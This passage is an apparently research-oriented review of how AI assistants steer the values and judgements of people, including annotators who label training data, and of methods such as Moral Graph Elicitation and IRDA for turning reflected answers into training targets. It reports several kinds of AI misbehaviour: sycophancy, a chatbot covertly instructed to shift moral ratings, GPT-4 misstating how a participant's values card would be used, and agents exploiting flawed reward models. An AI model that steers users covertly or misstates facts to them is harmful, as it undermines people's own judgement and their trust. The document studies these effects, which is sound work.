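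The two opposed groups ended up 1.34 points apart, which shows how far a brief instruction to the model can move people. Their changes averaged −0.29, close to the −0.37 among people who talked to the model with no position, so all three conversations seem to share a pull of about a third of a point towards "not far enough". The model's training may have caused this pull. But widely accepted arguments may also be easier to find on that side, and some people may have been reluctant to tell researchers that feminism had gone too far. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

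Frantzi and colleagues counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model reinforced the person's opinion and avoided any real challenge to it. These conversations did not change opinions more than the others, but people who had them felt that the model agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive. They conclude that sycophancy affects how a conversation feels and that the arguments are what change opinions. The second claim has weaker support than the first because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, and the 95 percent confidence interval for sycophancy's effect on opinion runs from about −0.54 to +0.44 points. That range includes effects as large as the one the model had with no assigned position.

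People found the model about equally persuasive in all three groups, even though it had moved them by different amounts. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mismatch in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Their participants decided how much to donate after discussing it with an AI, discussing it with another person or getting no advice. They judged the AI more convincing, more trustworthy and more sycophantic than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. This suggests that a change in what people say may not carry over to what they do with money at stake. Together, the two results also mean that how persuasive people find an adviser is a poor guide to how much it influences them.

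### Directed persuasion and its duration

The shift in values after a neutral conversation faded within minutes, but the effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then had eight conversations. In four, a chatbot had hidden instructions to argue for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. In the other four, a second chatbot discussed only subjects unrelated to morality.

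When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. The neutral chats produced no significant change. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the changes during that time were not statistically significant.

Some of the movement could have happened without persuasion. A person who gives an unusually high or low rating tends to give a more moderate one next time, and the chatbot always argued toward the middle. The neutral chats covered acts with both high and low ratings, so their shifts toward the middle would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

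Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the persuasion, because they liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice an argument and still like the chatbot that makes it. The neutral chats are also limited evidence about reflection assistants. Talking about another topic did not change moral judgements, but a non-directive conversation about the moral question itself might.

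The different durations don't necessarily conflict. Rahman and colleagues measured people's general priorities after they had moved on to a new case, whereas Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again. The rater's general priorities could return to normal within minutes while the conversation's effect on her judgement of these two replies persists.

### Regret and approval afterwards

People often act on what a chatbot tells them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 participants. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 percent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60 percent of the control group.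 Even among people who had called their problem very severe, 62 percent said they had followed it.

Two to three weeks later, their well-being was no better than the control group's. This suggests that the advice did little good on average, but it doesn't show that people regretted taking it. Someone who leaves a bad relationship on a chatbot's advice may be no happier three weeks later but still be sure that leaving was the right decision.

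In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether an AI's access to personal information affected how much people regretted disclosing information to it, not how much they regretted its influence on them. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI every day for five days. Some used an assistant that remembered earlier conversations or had a profile of them, and others used one that had no such information. Everyone used an AI, so the trial offers no comparison with people who didn't.

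The clearest examples of regret come from real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025. The Anthropic-led study looked for signs that a conversation had led someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

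| What happened to the person | Share of conversations | How people typically reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted false beliefs and often acted on them | 0.048% | Most went on believing |
| Acted against their own values | 0.018% | Many expressed regret |
| Made value judgements that were not their own | None detected | None detected |

People in the second group had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". They could recognise the problem because they could still compare the message with a standard of their own, and often because the recipient had reacted badly. People who had adopted a conspiracy theory lacked such a standard, because each new event seemed to confirm the theory.

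The zero in the last row is weak evidence that Claude does not change people's values. Sharma and colleagues could detect such a change only if the person recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone who has adopted Claude's view of her partner would see no harm to report. The researchers did find conversations in which people repeatedly asked Claude for moral verdicts and accepted them with little resistance, but they could not tell from the transcripts which verdicts the people would have reached on their own.

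Users' immediate approval is even less helpful. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these harms got more thumbs-up clicks than average. Some of these users may sincerely want to hand over a decision, and that isn't necessarily a mistake. But a developer who relied on the clicks would conclude that the riskier conversations were better.

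People can also come to approve of the assistant itself. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants spent five minutes sharing an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards they thought better of the AI as a source of support, whether or not they had wanted to talk to one. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70 percent chose an AI for a future conversation. So if developers ask a rater after a session whether she approves of the procedure, the session may have influenced her answer too.

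### When endorsement cannot detect steering

The rater can reject an influence if she notices it, or if the answer it led to conflicts with something she still cares about. If she doesn't notice the influence and her standards have changed along with her answer, she will sincerely endorse the new answer, which is the circularity objection in practice.

Her own view of whether the assistant favoured a side is not enough to show whether it did. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people often misjudged which position an AI had taken. A leaning in a series of questions is presumably harder to detect than an openly stated position.

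An invented example shows how little endorsement may then be worth. Suppose half of all changed answers are improvements by the person's own standards and half result from steering, and that people later stand by 90 percent of the improvements. If they stand by only 30 percent of the steered answers, the probability that an endorsed answer is an improvement is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 percent.

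If they stand by 80 percent of the steered answers, it falls to 53 percent, barely better than before anyone asked. The gap between the two endorsement rates is therefore what matters, and a trial that reports only a high overall rate doesn't measure it. The regret over Claude's messages suggests that the gap can be wide when an AI has acted against standards the person still holds, but the conspiracy cases suggest that it can be narrow when the AI has changed what the person believes.

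### Several assistants with different leanings

In the trial described earlier, separate groups of raters talk to assistants that lean towards A or towards B. Developers would learn how easily raters in general can be steered, but not whether this rater was steered. To check her answer, they could have her talk to both assistants and see whether she reaches B each time. But the first assistant would already have influenced her by the time she talked to the second, so they would also have to reverse the order for half the raters and compare the results.

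This check would miss any leaning that the assistants share. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards personal focus, and the six models in DeliberationBench had very similar effects on political views. The effects of the three models in Rahman and colleagues' study did not differ significantly, so anyone who compared only those models might have concluded that they were neutral. Comparing them with the group that read a fixed text revealed the shift. Even if the trial uses models from several companies, it still needs to give them different leanings and include people who reflect without any assistant.

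Two assistants assigned to opposite sides may also argue them unequally well. When GPT-4o had to argue that feminism had gone too far, it used cautious, softened language in 89 percent of conversations and changed the subject to avoid an argument in 55 percent. The figures were far lower when it argued the opposite. If both of the rater's assistants lead her to B, the one assigned to argue for A may have argued badly. To find out, developers would need to read the transcripts, preferably with someone who favours A.

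### Asking again later

Asking the rater again after a delay would reveal influences that wear off. The shift in Rahman and colleagues' study disappeared after one more task, so a short break before she records her second answer might remove part of the effect with little extra effort. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals limit the assistant's influence by keeping the prompt short, but they don't determine which question the assistant asks.

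A delay would miss changes like those Teng and colleagues found after two weeks. It may also work less well for a particular answer than for general values, because rereading the man's message and the two replies could remind her of the assistant's points. If she goes back to A, asking her why could help show whether she has rejected those points or only forgotten them, provided she can explain her reasons accurately.

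### Showing the person what moved them

After the session, developers could show the rater which considerations she raised and which came from the assistant, how much of the conversation each took up, and where her final reasons use the assistant's words. She could then remove any consideration she does not accept and answer again. This would probably work best against distorted restatements, because if she sees her word "interrogates" beside the assistant's "practical questions", she can say which one she meant.

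Frantzi and colleagues also suggest telling users when a chatbot is accommodating them, but they did not test this. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work on a biased writing assistant in which most people were unaware of its influence and warnings did not reduce it. A record of the rater's own conversation might work better because it is more specific than a general warning, but this has yet to be tested.

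Even an accurate record of the conversation would not show what caused her to switch. In Rahman and colleagues' study, how much a person's advice echoed the AI did not explain how far their values had shifted, so the words she borrowed from the assistant may not show what changed her mind. Her own explanation may be no more reliable, since people in the choice-blindness experiments justified answers they had never given. The record would also leave out any consideration that neither she nor the assistant mentioned. If neither brought up the man's health, she would have to notice the omission herself.

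Disclosure can also cause errors. The rater may cross out the question about savings because it came from the assistant, even though she would have accepted it from a friend. The source of a reason does not determine whether it is a good one by her standards. It would be fairer to ask her to judge some considerations before telling her who raised them.

These checks could all miss a lasting change that the assistant causes in what the rater cares about, if the assistant's leaning is common to current models and she recognises the new concern as her own. The change could be detected only by comparing group averages with those of people who reflected without an assistant. Developers would then know that the assistant had moved some raters towards B, but not which ones, and some of them may have had good reasons to move.

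## Turning reflected answers into a training target

A label for reply B leaves out most of what the rater worked out in her session. She wants the chatbot to ask about savings only when it cannot tell whether the man can afford to leave, and she would have liked some praise before the question.

Researchers have tried to keep more of the session in two ways. Moral Graph Elicitation turns each person's reasons into a short description of a value, then combines the descriptions from hundreds of people into one guide for a shared model. Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), the system that Blair and colleagues tested with the apple-picking agent, keeps the whole conversation and uses it to predict the participant's own judgements.

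### From an interview to a written value

Li (2026) points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are not the only ones who doubt that preferences are the right target. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to record people's values rather than their preferences in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*

The participants were 500 Americans who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three deliberately divisive requests to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion who wanted to know what to do, one from a parent who wanted a ten-year-old to stop avoiding homework, and one from someone who wanted a description of the weapons the January 6 rioters used.

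A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People tend to answer such questions with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot asked what good the rule was meant to protect, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for living by it. Each time, it tried to find out what they, or the person they admired, paid attention to when making a choice.

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, as long as those things matter to the person in themselves. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open is only a practical requirement, but the concern for quiet reflects something the person values.

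GPT-4 used the interview to write a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, and the person could ask it to change the card. About 97 percent of participants ended up with a card. The chatbot might ask the rater what she notices when a friend talks about quitting a job. If she notices whether the friend has already decided and whether they can pay the rent for a few months, her card might be titled "Grounded Encouragement" and list both.

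The interview can also lose part of a participant's view. One participant answered the abortion question by saying that life is sacred and the girl would be committing murder. After several questions about the participant's own choices, GPT-4 wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. GPT-4 replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with this participant, who then accepted it, but "only with fellow Christians". GPT-4's reply was wrong, because the card went into a graph meant to guide one model for everybody. The transcript shows no change to the card's wording after the participant set this condition.

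The card also omitted the participant's view of abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a success because they want to get past ideological slogans to the values behind them. But a person who thinks abortion is murder may hold that as a basic conviction. An earlier report on the same trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, acknowledges that there isn't always a value beneath a rule, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. The interview therefore limits the form an answer can take, even though it doesn't recommend an answer.

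### Votes on which value is wiser

The participants then compared values from other people's cards. Klingefjord and colleagues define one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against other concerns.

To make this easier to judge, GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who had moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. In one story, a parent who used to instil discipline tries to awaken the child's curiosity instead. Participants agreed that the parent had become wiser, apparently because curiosity is a better way to reach the sense of achievement that discipline was meant to produce. If the parent then moved from valuing curiosity to valuing a healthy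 family environment, Klingefjord and colleagues would call that a shift in focus rather than a gain in wisdom, because the parent would have decided that something different matters.

The distinction is close to the earlier test of whether the rater can explain her change of mind by a concern she already had. But participants applied the distinction to fictional characters, so their votes don't show which kind of change they had gone through themselves.

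When most voters thought the fictional person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. They identified the winning values with PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages by the links between them. If some people vote that curiosity is wiser than discipline, and others vote that a third value is wiser than curiosity, the votes for curiosity also count towards the third value. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals.

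The votes depend heavily on the stories, because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A test could reverse the story, as the lottery experiment reversed its rules, and show other participants an equally polished account of a parent who gives up curiosity for discipline. If most of them also thought this parent had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the writing more than the values. The arrows also rest on few votes, since 500 people with three stories each could cast at most 1,500, or 15 per arrow on average.

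A majority vote can still bring out knowledge that most voters lack. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations about the abortion request in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 percent of them. As more participants voted, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. They take this as evidence that the process can find experts' values without anyone naming the experts beforehand. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one value on one request, and that value appeared in only about 13 conversations.

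### What the participants endorsed

Afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented by the process. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people their own value in the graph, next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise. Of these people, 89 percent agreed that their value's position was fair.

Neither figure measures whether people's answers improved on their first ones. A person may feel that her card represents her well, but no better than the message she typed before the interview. She may also think it fair that another value ranks above hers without preferring that value. An appendix to the paper describes the second 89 percent figure differently, as the share of people who endorsed the wiser value over their own. That would be much stronger evidence that people changed their minds, but the main text describes a question about fairness, so the weaker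 reading is safer.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's report comes closer to the right comparison. It claims that people felt the cards expressed what they cared about even better than their "prior responses" did, but its text gives no figure. It also reports that 71 percent of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. Both results come from people who had just spent about 15 minutes on their cards and knew which version was new.

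Some participants endorsed a card that GPT-4 had written from another person's interview. To keep the graph small, software compared each new card with the existing ones before the participant saw it. If it found a match, the participant saw the existing card instead and said how well it expressed what they cared about. In a later check, 95 percent felt well represented by the merged value. Perhaps they shared that value, but people also accept descriptions because they are agreeable and vague, and participants in the choice-blindness experiments defended answers they had never given. Showing a few participants a well-written card that expresses a quite different value would help distinguish these explanations.

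Another result raises the same doubt. When asked which of several cards would be wise to apply to their request, participants chose cards from other requests as often as cards from their own (38.3 and 38.2 percent). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But the software had picked cards that resembled the participant's own, and some cards may be general enough to suit almost any request. A card that fits requests about abortion, homework and rioters' weapons equally well may give a chatbot little guidance on how to answer them.

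For comparison, two other groups of 300 Americans used Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on those of others. One group proposed general rules for a chatbot and the other discussed the abortion request. People who were interviewed rated their process higher than Pol.is users rated theirs on every question about legitimacy. A Pol.is statement is somewhat like a first answer, but the two processes involved different people, who rated the whole process rather than their individual answers. The comparison therefore supports the interviews and the graph as a way to consult the public, but it doesn't show that anyone's second answer was better than their first.

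### From the graph to a reward

Klingefjord and colleagues describe two ways to train on the graph. In the first, a language model writes several replies to a request, and software identifies the context and looks up the winning value for it. Human raters or another model then score how well each reply follows the points on that value's card. If the man who wants to quit starts to panic halfway through the conversation, the context changes and another value may apply. In the second, the model writes one reply from each relevant value, and a reply based on a wiser value counts as preferred to one based on a less wise value. Pairs of these replies can train an ordinary reward model.

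Either method gives the reward model information that the rater's label lacks. If her card says to check whether the man can pay the rent, a reply can earn credit for doing so even when it also praises him. The chatbot is also less likely to learn to question everyone. Developers can trace an odd reply back to a card and the interview behind it.

But the value that wins in the case of a man leaving his job might not be hers. If most people thought it wiser to respect a decision he had already made, the trained model would follow them, however carefully she had reflected. The graph is therefore a training target for the group as a whole. Klingefjord and colleagues left out arrows on which voters disagreed too much, about 4 percent of cases, and suggested separate personal models or another voting method for conflicts that no shared value can resolve.

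### A conversation as a personal reward model

IRDA avoids the vote by giving each person their own reward model. In the apple study, each person first names a value for the agent to follow, such as respect. The system has collected more than 1,000 short records of the agent's behaviour and grouped them by similarity. It shows the person the most typical record from each group, so that a few examples cover a wide range of behaviour. For each example, the person says in one to three sentences whether the agent is respectful and why.

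Next, a language model suggests features that might matter, such as whether the agent picks up garbage. If the person's idea of respect changes, they can go back and explain the first examples again. Blair and colleagues call this the preference construction loop.

In a second loop, the system looks for cases it cannot predict. A language model reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability that the person would call each new example aligned with the value or misaligned. Its uncertainty about an example is

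U = 1 − |p(aligned) − p(misaligned)|.

If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, U is 0.02 and there is little reason to ask the person about the example. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.90. The system asks the person to explain the example with the highest U, adds the explanation to the conversation and recalculates. It stops when the highest remaining U falls below a chosen threshold. In both studies, however, Blair and colleagues limited each loop to one round to save time.

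The final reward model has the whole transcript in its prompt. It gives a new piece of behaviour a reward of 1 if "aligned" is more probable than "misaligned", and 0 otherwise. The language model doesn't need retraining, because it infers the person's standard from the transcript each time. The rater's transcript would include her complaint about B's tone, so this reward model could in principle give a higher reward to a reply that combines praise with a question about savings.

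The uncertainty loop measures the language model's uncertainty, which may differ from the person's. The model can be confident in a wrong answer, and the system will then skip the example where a question was most needed. In other cases the model is uncertain because the person has no settled view, and asking the person may then create one.

### What the gain in accuracy measures

IRDA's gains of 9 and 12 percentage points over a system without the reflective dialogue are hard to interpret, because everyone labelled the test cases after the dialogue. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that the comparison system learned only from explanations the same people gave before they considered the suggested features. That system therefore had to use people's reasons from before they reflected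 to predict their answers afterwards.

Suppose a participant first thinks that respect means staying in one's own orchard, but decides during the dialogue that picking up garbage matters too. In the test, she marks an agent as disrespectful because it left its garbage, even though it stayed in its own orchard. The comparison system predicts "respectful", which is what she would have said before the dialogue, and the study counts this as an error. A system that described her first answers perfectly could score lower than IRDA simply because the dialogue had changed her mind.

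Something like this probably happened in the apple study. Many participants' ideas of respect became more complicated as they went along, and at least five of the 21 said the suggested features had made them reconsider or revise their definition. Each person had only 20 test cases, so a gain of 9 to 12 points is roughly two cases per person, and a few changes of mind could produce much of it.

The dialogue also gave IRDA more text about each person, which could help prediction even if nobody's view changed. Researchers could measure how much of the gain comes from the dialogue by asking the comparison group for more explained examples until both groups had spent the same time. The two versions of the work differ on whether the comparison system learned from an example chosen for its uncertainty, so it is hard to tell how much information that system had.

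A better test would have people label the same cases before and after the dialogue. If IRDA predicted both sets of labels more accurately than the comparison system, the dialogue would have helped people explain a view they already had. If it predicted only the later set more accurately, it would have captured a change in their views. To find out whether people preferred the change, researchers would still need to have them choose between their old and new labels without knowing which were which.

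### Where ordinary labels did better

Blair and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the labels alone, without explanations. Some learned from one person's 30 labels, and others from everyone's labels combined. The apple figures in the table are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on respectful cases and its accuracy on disrespectful ones, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent.

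| Reward model | What it learned from | Apple study | Self-driving car study |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRDA | Four or six explained examples and the dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | Explained examples | 59% | 53% |
| Personal network | 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Shared network | 30 labels from each participant | 48% | 77% |

In the apple study, the shared network did no better than guessing, although it had 630 labels. Between them, participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of participants relied on exactly the same ones. More labels from other people therefore did little to help predict any one person's answers. Participants in the self-driving car study agreed with one another more. They mostly counted casualties and checked who had obeyed the traffic rules. The networks in the table received each dilemma as a list of 26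 numbers describing it. When the personal networks learned from pictures of the dilemmas instead, their accuracy fell to 67 percent, while the shared network's stayed at 77 percent.

The time people spent makes the result less favourable to reflection. In the self-driving car study, the dialogue took 18 minutes and 28 seconds on average, while 50 labels took 11 minutes and 51 seconds. The personal network was trained on only 30 labels, which would take about 7 minutes at that speed, yet it was 79 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for the model based on the dialogue. In the apple study, the dialogue took 16 minutes and 30 labels took about 8, but the dialogue produced the better model. People might have labelled more slowly if they had not already thought about the task during the dialogue, so these comparisons somewhat favour the labels.

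The accuracies also come from old language models. The 2025 paper names GPT-3.5, but according to the earlier version by Blair and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo suggested the features. A current model could presumably make better use of both a transcript and a few explained examples, so the advantage of the dialogue might grow or shrink.

For chatbot replies, the value of reflection depends largely on which study the rater's task resembles more. A conversation with each person may be worth the time if people disagree about good advice as much as they disagreed about respect. But if they mostly share her concern about rent and differ only because they read the man's message carelessly, ordinary labels from many people may do better.

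### More reflection or more labels

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the general question as an open problem in *Cognitive Science*, from its research agenda: whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts training, given that they will produce fewer labels.

An invented case shows what the answer depends on. Developers want to know what share of raters would prefer reply B to reply A, and they can pay for 600 minutes of work. A quick label takes one minute and a reflected label takes eight, so they can afford 600 quick labels or 75 reflected ones, each from a different person. The expected squared error of their estimate is

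error = bias² + 0.25 / n,

where n is the number of labels. Bias is how far the estimate would be from the correct share even with unlimited labels. The other term is the error due to chance when opinion is evenly split, and it is smaller when one reply is clearly ahead.

| Labels | Bias | Bias² | 0.25 / n | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 quick | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | 0.0104 |
| 75 reflected | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0033 | 0.0037 |
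| 600 quick | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0013 |

The 75 reflected labels give a better estimate than the quick labels if A's warmth shifts the quick answers by more than about 6 percentage points, for example by 10. If the shift is only 3 points, the quick labels give a much better estimate, even though each one is slightly worse than a reflected label.

Budget size also matters, because extra labels reduce the chance error but not the bias. With ten times the money and a quick-label bias of 3 points, the error is 0.0009 for 6,000 quick labels and 0.0007 for 750 reflected ones, so reflection becomes the better choice. A large laboratory could therefore have more reason than a small one to pay for reflection, even if their raters make the same mistakes.

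Reflection can also add bias. If the assistant steers people towards B by 10 points, the error of the 75 reflected labels rises to 0.0133, the highest so far. Collecting more labels would not remove this bias, because the same assistant would push each new rater the same way.

Developers would not know these biases in advance, and a small pilot would not reveal them. Suppose they ask 75 raters for both a first and a reflected answer, and 30 percent change their minds, some in each direction. The standard error of the average shift would be about 6 percentage points, so developers could easily confuse a shift of 3 points with one of 10. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would require about 750 raters.

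A more accurate estimate of the share of raters who prefer each answer may not change what the chatbot learns. If 90 percent of raters prefer B on reflection, a bias of 10 points towards A still leaves B far ahead, and the reward model will score B higher. If 55 percent prefer B, the same bias puts A ahead. Developers could save money by collecting quick labels for everything and using reflection only where opinion is closely divided.

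However, a vote can be close even when no rater finds the choice difficult, since two groups can each be certain of opposite answers. According to research cited by AISI, people should ideally decide both very easy and very hard questions quickly. An easy choice needs no more thought, and more thought may not improve the answer to a very hard one. AISI asks whether raters can learn to judge how much time a choice deserves. Choices with conflicting considerations, like the harder ones in the kidney study, may be worth more time, but that study did not test whether more thought would settle them.

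AISI also asks whether training would improve if labels from confident raters counted for more. If the labels were collected after a reflection session, this weighting would give extra influence to any assistant that raises people's confidence by approving of what they say, as the assistant for annotators did.

### What counts as bias

The formula treats bias as if everyone agreed on the correct share. AISI can assume this because it defines every output as having a quality that someone could know in theory, even if raters can't see it at the time. That definition suits a computer program that either works or crashes, but not the rater's choice between encouragement and caution.

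To choose between reflected and quick labels, developers have to decide what the labels should estimate. If they treat the reflected answers as correct, the reflected labels have no bias by definition, and all the bias is attributed to the quick ones. If they treat the first answers as correct, the reverse is true. They could instead use the answers that raters pick blind a month later, which doesn't assume that either set of labels is unbiased. But they would have to collect those later answers from both groups before they could estimate the bias, and a lasting influence from the assistant could still be counted as a correction.

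The formula also estimates a single share for all raters. A method can have no bias on average even if it moves half the raters towards the answers they would stand by and half away from them. The average may be all that developers of a shared chatbot need, but with IRDA's personal reward models, those errors would matter to each person they affected.

### Judging the trained model

None of these calculations shows how a trained model would behave. Blair and colleagues did not train an agent, but they cite an earlier study in which agents trained with more accurate reward models were more accurate themselves, and suggest that their results would also hold for trained agents. That is plausible as a rough guide, but training also leads an agent to find whatever behaviour earns a reward, including behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Blair and colleagues propose having people correct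 the agent as it learns, which would let them catch such mistakes.

Training a separate model for every rater would also take a lot of computation. An agent may need millions of steps to learn a behaviour, and IRDA would have to consult a language model about its rewards throughout. Blair and colleagues suggest having the language model write a reward function in code instead, which would take less computation but be less flexible. Developers who want one chatbot for everyone could combine the personal reward models using a stated rule, such as protecting the person who would be worst off. They would then have to decide how to settle disagreements between people, which Moral Graph Elicitation leaves to votes.

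Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model for their paper either, though they were preparing to train one on a larger graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute lists a large "synthetic moral graph", meant for training an open model, as work in progress. The funding site Manifund lists a grant for a model trained on a moral graph, with money for crowd workers to evaluate it and plans for an academic paper. The institute has also trained *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model derived from Meta's Llama 3.1, on artificially generated conversations about values. It is meant to give more thoughtful replies to harmful, heavy or exploratory questions.

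This model shows that developers can train on explicit descriptions of values. But if a language model generated the training conversations, the result doesn't show whether training a chatbot on particular people's reflected answers makes it serve those people better. Good ratings from crowd workers wouldn't show this either, because the workers would be judging the replies by their own standards.

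*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a test that goes back to the same people, though it tests predictions of their answers rather than a trained chatbot's behaviour. Participants played a role-playing game about privacy, and the researchers used a version of GPT, given instructions and background material from anthropology, to infer each participant's moral outlook from records of their play. A few days later, participants answered ten yes-or-no questions, and the researchers compared their answers with the model's predictions. The researchers also compared this version with one that had no anthropological material and one that had only the participants' records. The delay makes the test more demanding than IRDA's because passing effects of the session have some time to fade. To see whether the game had improved anyone's answers, the researchers would also need answers from before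 the game and a way for participants to choose between the two sets.

IRDA would make it fairly simple to run the blind comparison proposed at the start, between a model trained on first answers and one trained on reflected answers. Researchers could train one apple-picking agent on each participant's explanations from before the dialogue, a second on the full transcript, and a third on what the participant had written alone.

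The same test is harder to interpret for a moral graph, because the model follows values that others may have voted above the participant's own. The person who wanted religious encouragement "only with fellow Christians" might dislike the trained model even if the card were accurate and the vote were fair. The Meaning Alignment Institute notes that its participants judged only the process, and expects them to be less satisfied once the graph has consequences that some of them disagree with.
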